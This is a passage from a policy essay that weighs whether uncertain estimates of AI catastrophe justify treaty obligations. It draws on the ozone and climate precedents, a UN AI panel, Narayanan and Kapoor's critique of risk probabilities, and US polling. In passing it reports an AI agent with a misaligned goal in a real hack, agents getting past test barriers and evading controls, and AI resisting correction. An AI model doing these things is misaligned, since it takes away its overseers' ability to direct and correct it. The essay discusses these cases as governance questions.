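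Sunstein argues that a treaty has the best prospects when the countries that contribute most to a problem also have the most to lose from it. AI is closer to ozone than to climate in this respect. One projection he cites put the damage from 2.5°C of warming at 4.9% of GDP for India but only 0.45% for the United States and 0.22% for China. An AI catastrophe would harm both the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so their governments would have a strong reason of their own to act if they came to believe in the danger.

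The ozone precedent best supports AI commitments whose burdens are small relative to the danger they remove. The Montreal Protocol was worthwhile for the United States even if the probability of the danger was below 1%. The AI treaty in the earlier example has a similar threshold of 0.9%, but that would rise to 26% if the treaty delayed new medicines by ten years. The ozone case doesn't show that governments would accept such a burdensome commitment on disputed evidence.

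### What scientific panels have settled

The ozone negotiators relied on joint assessments. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on the one published in 1986, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. The protocol then set up permanent panels to review the science and the available technology, and their findings guided each tightening of the controls. Benedick credits the panels with reducing the uncertainty and making further controls easier to agree on. The negotiators' task was also easier because everyone could measure ozone, and scientists could test the theory of its depletion by flying an aircraft through the ozone hole.

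Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, partly on the ozone model. In 1995 the panel cautiously reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it called human-caused warming unequivocal. But its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5–4.5°C in both 1990 and 2013, before it narrowed to 2.5–4°C in 2021. Agreement that a danger is real can come decades before agreement on its size. Such agreement also didn't produce binding cuts by itself, since the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol after the panel's 1995 finding.

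AI now has two such bodies. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs with backing from about 30 countries, published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The first recorded an unresolved disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

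The UN General Assembly created the other body, a panel of 40 experts, in August 2025. Its *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could accept that statement, because it is about the lack of a guarantee.

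In September the panel examined the Hugging Face hack. It reported in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that an AI agent in a real system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. This is broader than AI catastrophe as defined here, because the loss need not be permanent. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

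Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute the panel's account of what went wrong. They argue that it presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the company's liability. The panel does say that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so the two sides differ partly in emphasis. This difference affects what a treaty should contain, since stricter liability would address careless companies but do less about training methods that produce unwanted goals.

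Critics have also challenged the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. When the IPCC was founded, environmental groups similarly feared that governments would distort its findings. Benedick thought its later record had largely answered these fears.

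The AI panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel could help by agreeing on measurements, such as how often agents evade controls under standard conditions, which would give the two camps the same data to argue from. But there is no test comparable to the flight through the ozone hole for the last step in the dispute, whether an AI could permanently defeat everyone trying to stop it.

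## The objection that disagreement makes costly obligations unjustifiable

If no test can settle whether an AI could defeat everyone trying to stop it, perhaps that possibility doesn't give states the right to impose costly obligations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made this case most fully. They argue that nobody can give the people who would bear the restrictions a good enough reason to accept them, and their argument doesn't depend on the risk being low.

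Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reason roughly as follows:

- A probability deserves trust only if it rests on similar past cases, a tested theory or a forecaster with a proven record on such questions.
- Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on none of these.
- A liberal state may restrict people only on grounds it can justify to them, not on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".
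- Governments therefore shouldn't restrict AI development because of these estimates.

Nobody can calculate the risk of AI catastrophe from past cases, as car insurers do with accidents. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but they can estimate how often large ones should hit from physics and the thousands of small impacts they have recorded. AI risk has no comparable basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found the same speculation that anyone might offer. The forecasts varied accordingly, with a quarter of the AI specialists putting the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter putting it at 0.25% or less.

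Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such numbers, but not to academics or companies using them, or to probabilities for one-off events in general. Unlike a private forecaster, a government that stops people from releasing AI models owes an explanation, especially when the restriction burdens some people much more than others.

### How bad the numbers are

Defenders of forecasting reply that vague words are worse than numbers. In December 2021, an article in Foreign Policy said Russia probably wouldn't attack Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance that it would at 34% that month, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Numbers let people see how opinion shifts and later check who was right. That is a good reason to ask for them, but it doesn't make the estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe accurate. The Ukraine forecasters could learn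 from many earlier invasions and follow Russian troop movements.

Even excellent data may not produce a usable probability of extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* illustrates this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending the trend in deaths per attack to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists kill everyone in the next 50 years. But an attack that killed everyone would be about ten million times as large as the largest attacks in the data, and a slight bend in the trend would change the estimate a thousandfold. Most estimates of extinction from human causes would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, including those for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but governments still prepare for both.

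Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records could identify the right forecaster. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. On a random mix of questions, showing that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those figures are so large because the rare events are scattered among ordinary ones. Checking only the rare events would expose the error after a few hundred cases, but there aren't that many dangers comparable to AI catastrophe.

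Those who raise this objection suspect that estimates of the risk are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Modesty can also inflate estimates. *Eight reasons* imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

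Other habits make estimates too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplying. He probably went wrong by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Someone who gets a tiny probability of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can make the same mistake.

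Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat these estimates as measurements. What a government should do about that is less clear.

### Doubt applies to reassuring numbers too

The 2024 essay concludes that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. But if nobody can estimate how large the risk is without restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor think they would because they expect restrictions to leave AI in fewer hands and the world less prepared if a dangerous model leaks. These arguments are plausible, but so are the arguments that AI agents will resist correction. If opponents of a treaty can rely on plausible arguments without estimating probabilities, its supporters can too.

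*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until they measured its path more precisely. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks a lower priority.

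The asteroid supports that objection, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by making more observations. But if a mission to deflect the asteroid had needed to launch before they finished, governments would have had to decide based on the 2% estimate. If a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to study it, but it doesn't help a government that must decide before the results arrive.

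The expectation that AI will behave like earlier technologies is also a forecast. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that some of the 2025 essay's predictions, those about AI's ability to forecast and persuade, have already failed or soon will. Such failures make it harder to accept the reassuring view without argument, though they don't show that AI will escape control.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't have equal burdens, because whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the estimate behind the restriction. They would demand the same of anyone who used a very low estimate to justify a restriction. Their case therefore depends more on what makes a restriction legitimate than on how well people can forecast.

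### Acting without a probability

States have accepted binding duties to guard against dangers that nobody could quantify. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires them to avoid harming Earth's environment with material brought back from space. The United States quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon, then dropped the practice after the crews of three landings had brought back no germs. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain genetic engineering experiments. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health set strict rules for the research it funded in this field, and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

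Those precautions were cheap or temporary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe a worse experience with encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, and proposed giving itself access to all private communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

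These cases are too few to show how often such precautions turn out well, but they show that governments need not wait for a reliable probability and that a mistaken restriction can block benefits few people foresaw.

### Is permission neutral?

Both restricting AI development and allowing it need a justification, because allowing it can impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. A company that lost control of its AI could kill people who had never used its products or lived in a country able to regulate it. Governments usually limit what a factory puts into a river without waiting for the factory's consent.

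Universal consent is an impossible standard, though. Aeroplanes fly over people who never agreed to the risk of a crash. Most people accept such risks because they share in the benefits and the law keeps the danger small. AI developers can promise widely shared benefits, but few laws address loss of control, and those are new. A long halt would also put people at risk without their consent, since some patients would die waiting for treatments that AI could have found.

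The best reason to favour permission is that a restriction certainly burdens the developers it stops, while the AI may be controllable, in which case building it would put nobody at risk of this catastrophe. So it is fair to expect a stronger case from those who want the restriction. But a government that demanded proof before acting would place the whole burden of a mistake on the people the catastrophe killed.

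It also matters which freedom a treaty restricts. A cap on large training runs directly limits a fairly small number of well-funded organisations. The MIRI draft also restricts what scientists may study and publish, a freedom that liberal states protect much more strongly than the freedom to train large models.

### Disagreement over facts and over values

Philosophers developed the idea of public justification largely for disputes about religion and morality. A state shouldn't force people to observe the Sabbath, because those outside the faith have no reason of their own to accept the rule. The dispute over AI catastrophe is mostly about facts, and people who disagree about facts can often agree on what would count as evidence. A sceptic can't check a revelation in the way they can inspect the logs of an agent that broke out of a test.

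That difference doesn't fully answer the objection. John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with public justification, held that arguments about basic political questions may rely on scientific conclusions only when these aren't controversial. If governments had applied that limit to every costly law, they could hardly have agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The AI camps also disagree about more than facts. Narayanan and Kapoor think evidence is unlikely to resolve the camps' differences in outlook, and if no evidence could settle the dispute, it would start to resemble a religious one.

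It is more workable to judge an obligation by what a sceptic would have to accept. A government that wants companies to report AI incidents can argue that informed people haven't ruled catastrophe out and that reporting is a small burden. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can accept both claims, so the government needn't persuade anyone that the risk is 10%. By contrast, the treaty in the earlier example, which delays new medicines by ten years, had a break-even probability of 26%, even if it removed a fifth of the risk. A government proposing that treaty would be asking people to give up a great deal because of a belief that most AI researchers don't hold.

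People who put the risk at 50% could just as reasonably reject a policy of letting companies carry on. If each side can reject the other's policy, no policy is justifiable to everyone, and a democracy has to fall back on a fair procedure, with open debate, a vote and a chance to reverse the decision. A treaty approved by two thirds of the US Senate would have passed a demanding version of that procedure, though only on behalf of Americans.

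### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. Their 2025 essay recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from many kinds of shock. They propose four sorts of policy:

- protecting institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press;
- funding research on risks, requiring transparency from developers, and building technical expertise and international cooperation;
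- setting up early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers;
- encouraging competition, openly released models and a variety of regulators.

They accept that the measures in the last group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. They expect the other measures to help whatever happens. The treaty proposals call much of this "readiness".

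Nobody recovers from an AI catastrophe, so resilience helps only if it stops a smaller failure from becoming permanent. Governments have also been slow to adopt resilience measures. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

The 2026 essay calls an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The essay is mainly about misuse, where a criminal does the damage and the AI company only made the tool. But if an AI escapes its developer's control, the developer is responsible, so a compute cap in a properly ratified treaty would be extraordinary mostly because it acts before the harm.

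The two critics also seem willing to restrict one kind of AI development. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario that can end in human extinction. In it, both groups support independent audits and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break.

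In another 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that a fully closed loop, with no human bottleneck, is arguably a "more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds, because people could lose their ability to oversee the process. He gives no probability, so he evidently doesn't think every limit on development has to wait for a reliable estimate.

### Experts with something to gain

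Another objection is that the people issuing warnings profit from them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that talk of extinction benefits someone in the industry and draws attention away from present harms, such as scams using faked videos. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, which could appeal to investors.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a case that outsiders can't easily judge. Anthropic commissioned a report from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress in one, and that 80% of the acceleration came from AI's help with writing code. Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence, saying it could help competitors. The report came out shortly before the company's stock-market listing at a target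 valuation of $1.4 trillion.

Companies that would lose money under a treaty have an incentive to play the danger down. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were companies protecting their interests. Staff at safety organisations have the opposite incentive, because they need donors to stay worried. However, a researcher who resigns from an AI company to warn people may be giving up a fortune.

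When someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to seek independent evidence rather than to assume the claim is false. It is also a reason to read the treaty text closely. The MIRI draft, for example, would let people keep using models that already exceed the cap but would prevent newcomers from training rival models.

### Other speculative dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would act on an unexplained claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. If disputed estimates are enough to justify a treaty on AI, they might seem to justify a treaty on every other frightening story.

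If telescopes picked up a fleet of alien spacecraft due in 20 years, governments would prepare, even with no past cases, tested theory or proven forecasters to rely on. AI differs from this example because companies are spending heavily to build the systems in question, and some of their agents have already got past the barriers around tests.

The worry about equal treatment is more serious for costly duties. Ten readiness duties like the one priced earlier, each for a different danger, would cost $880 a person over ten years, while ten treaties that each cost 2% of income would take a fifth of everyone's income for a decade.

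### Who would hold the power

The objection about power would apply even if everyone agreed that catastrophe was likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that guarding against superintelligence means putting AI under central control, while guarding against people who use AI to dominate others means spreading it widely. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, most services will depend on the same ones. A flaw in one model could affect every service that uses it, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Windows in the 2000s.

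They also expect enforcement to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper, and the figures behind the MIRI draft support this. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a training run too small to be monitored under the draft could match one at today's cap within five years. Inspectors would then have to monitor far smaller computers, or governments would have to police research, as the draft proposes.

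Advocates of a slowdown reply that a race concentrates power faster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would advance gradually and together. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a similar deal, under which superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade spent making it safe and spreading its power.

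A treaty between rivals would prevent either government from running the inspections alone. It would give less protection to people inside each country, whose own government would learn who owns computing power and what researchers are doing. Advocates would need to include courts, publication rules and an expiry date to make the promise of shared power credible.

### What public opinion can justify

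Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026.

| Poll | What it asked | Too fast, or should slow or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
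| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled Americans about a week apart, yet support for stopping AI development was 30% in one poll and 12% in the other. Opinion may have shifted a little, but the wording probably explains most of the gap. Quinnipiac offered respondents a pause that would end once someone had evaluated safety, which sounds much milder than stopping development outright.

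The reasons also vary. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, but nearly as many put a high priority on protecting workers. One truck driver they interviewed feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a cap on the largest general-purpose models might do nothing to prevent that.

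None of these questions mentioned a treaty, its cost or the inspections it would need. Majority opinion also doesn't show that a danger is real, or provide the justification that a government owes to people who disagree. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

The polls weaken any claim that Americans have quietly consented to the present pace of AI development. They also suggest that politicians could propose limits without defying the public, though voters may not trust them to do it well. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 39% trusted neither party on AI. All five polls covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people that a catastrophe, or a worldwide delay in new medicines, would affect.

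### Which obligations survive

This objection has little force against readiness obligations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want incident reports, transparency, whistleblower protection and more international cooperation, and their argument allows states to make such duties binding. They also want policy to respond to new evidence, so a readiness treaty should include regular reviews.

The objection defeats only some conditional commitments. A trigger such as a 0.002% annual risk of losing control relies on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. A commitment could instead use an observable trigger, such as a fully closed loop of AI research. Once inspectors had confirmed that a company was running such a loop, the limit would rest on something sceptics could check.

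Compute caps are harder to defend, and an average of expert estimates isn't enough to justify them. A government would have to explain how control could fail, show why reporting and testing wouldn't be enough, and win a vote. It might be able to do this for a temporary cap set above the compute used for the largest existing models. It would struggle to do so for the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations, which would stop work already under way, perhaps for decades, and impose heavy losses on people who have reasonable grounds for thinking the danger is tiny.

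A prohibition that extends to research is the hardest to justify. It restricts the freedom to investigate and publish, gives governments the most power, and could continue until experts agree, which may never happen. On the evidence available in 2026, no government could justify such a prohibition to a well-informed sceptic. Leaders who believed that catastrophe was more likely than not might still think it right to impose one, but they would be asking sceptics to defer to a judgement that the sceptics had good reason to reject.
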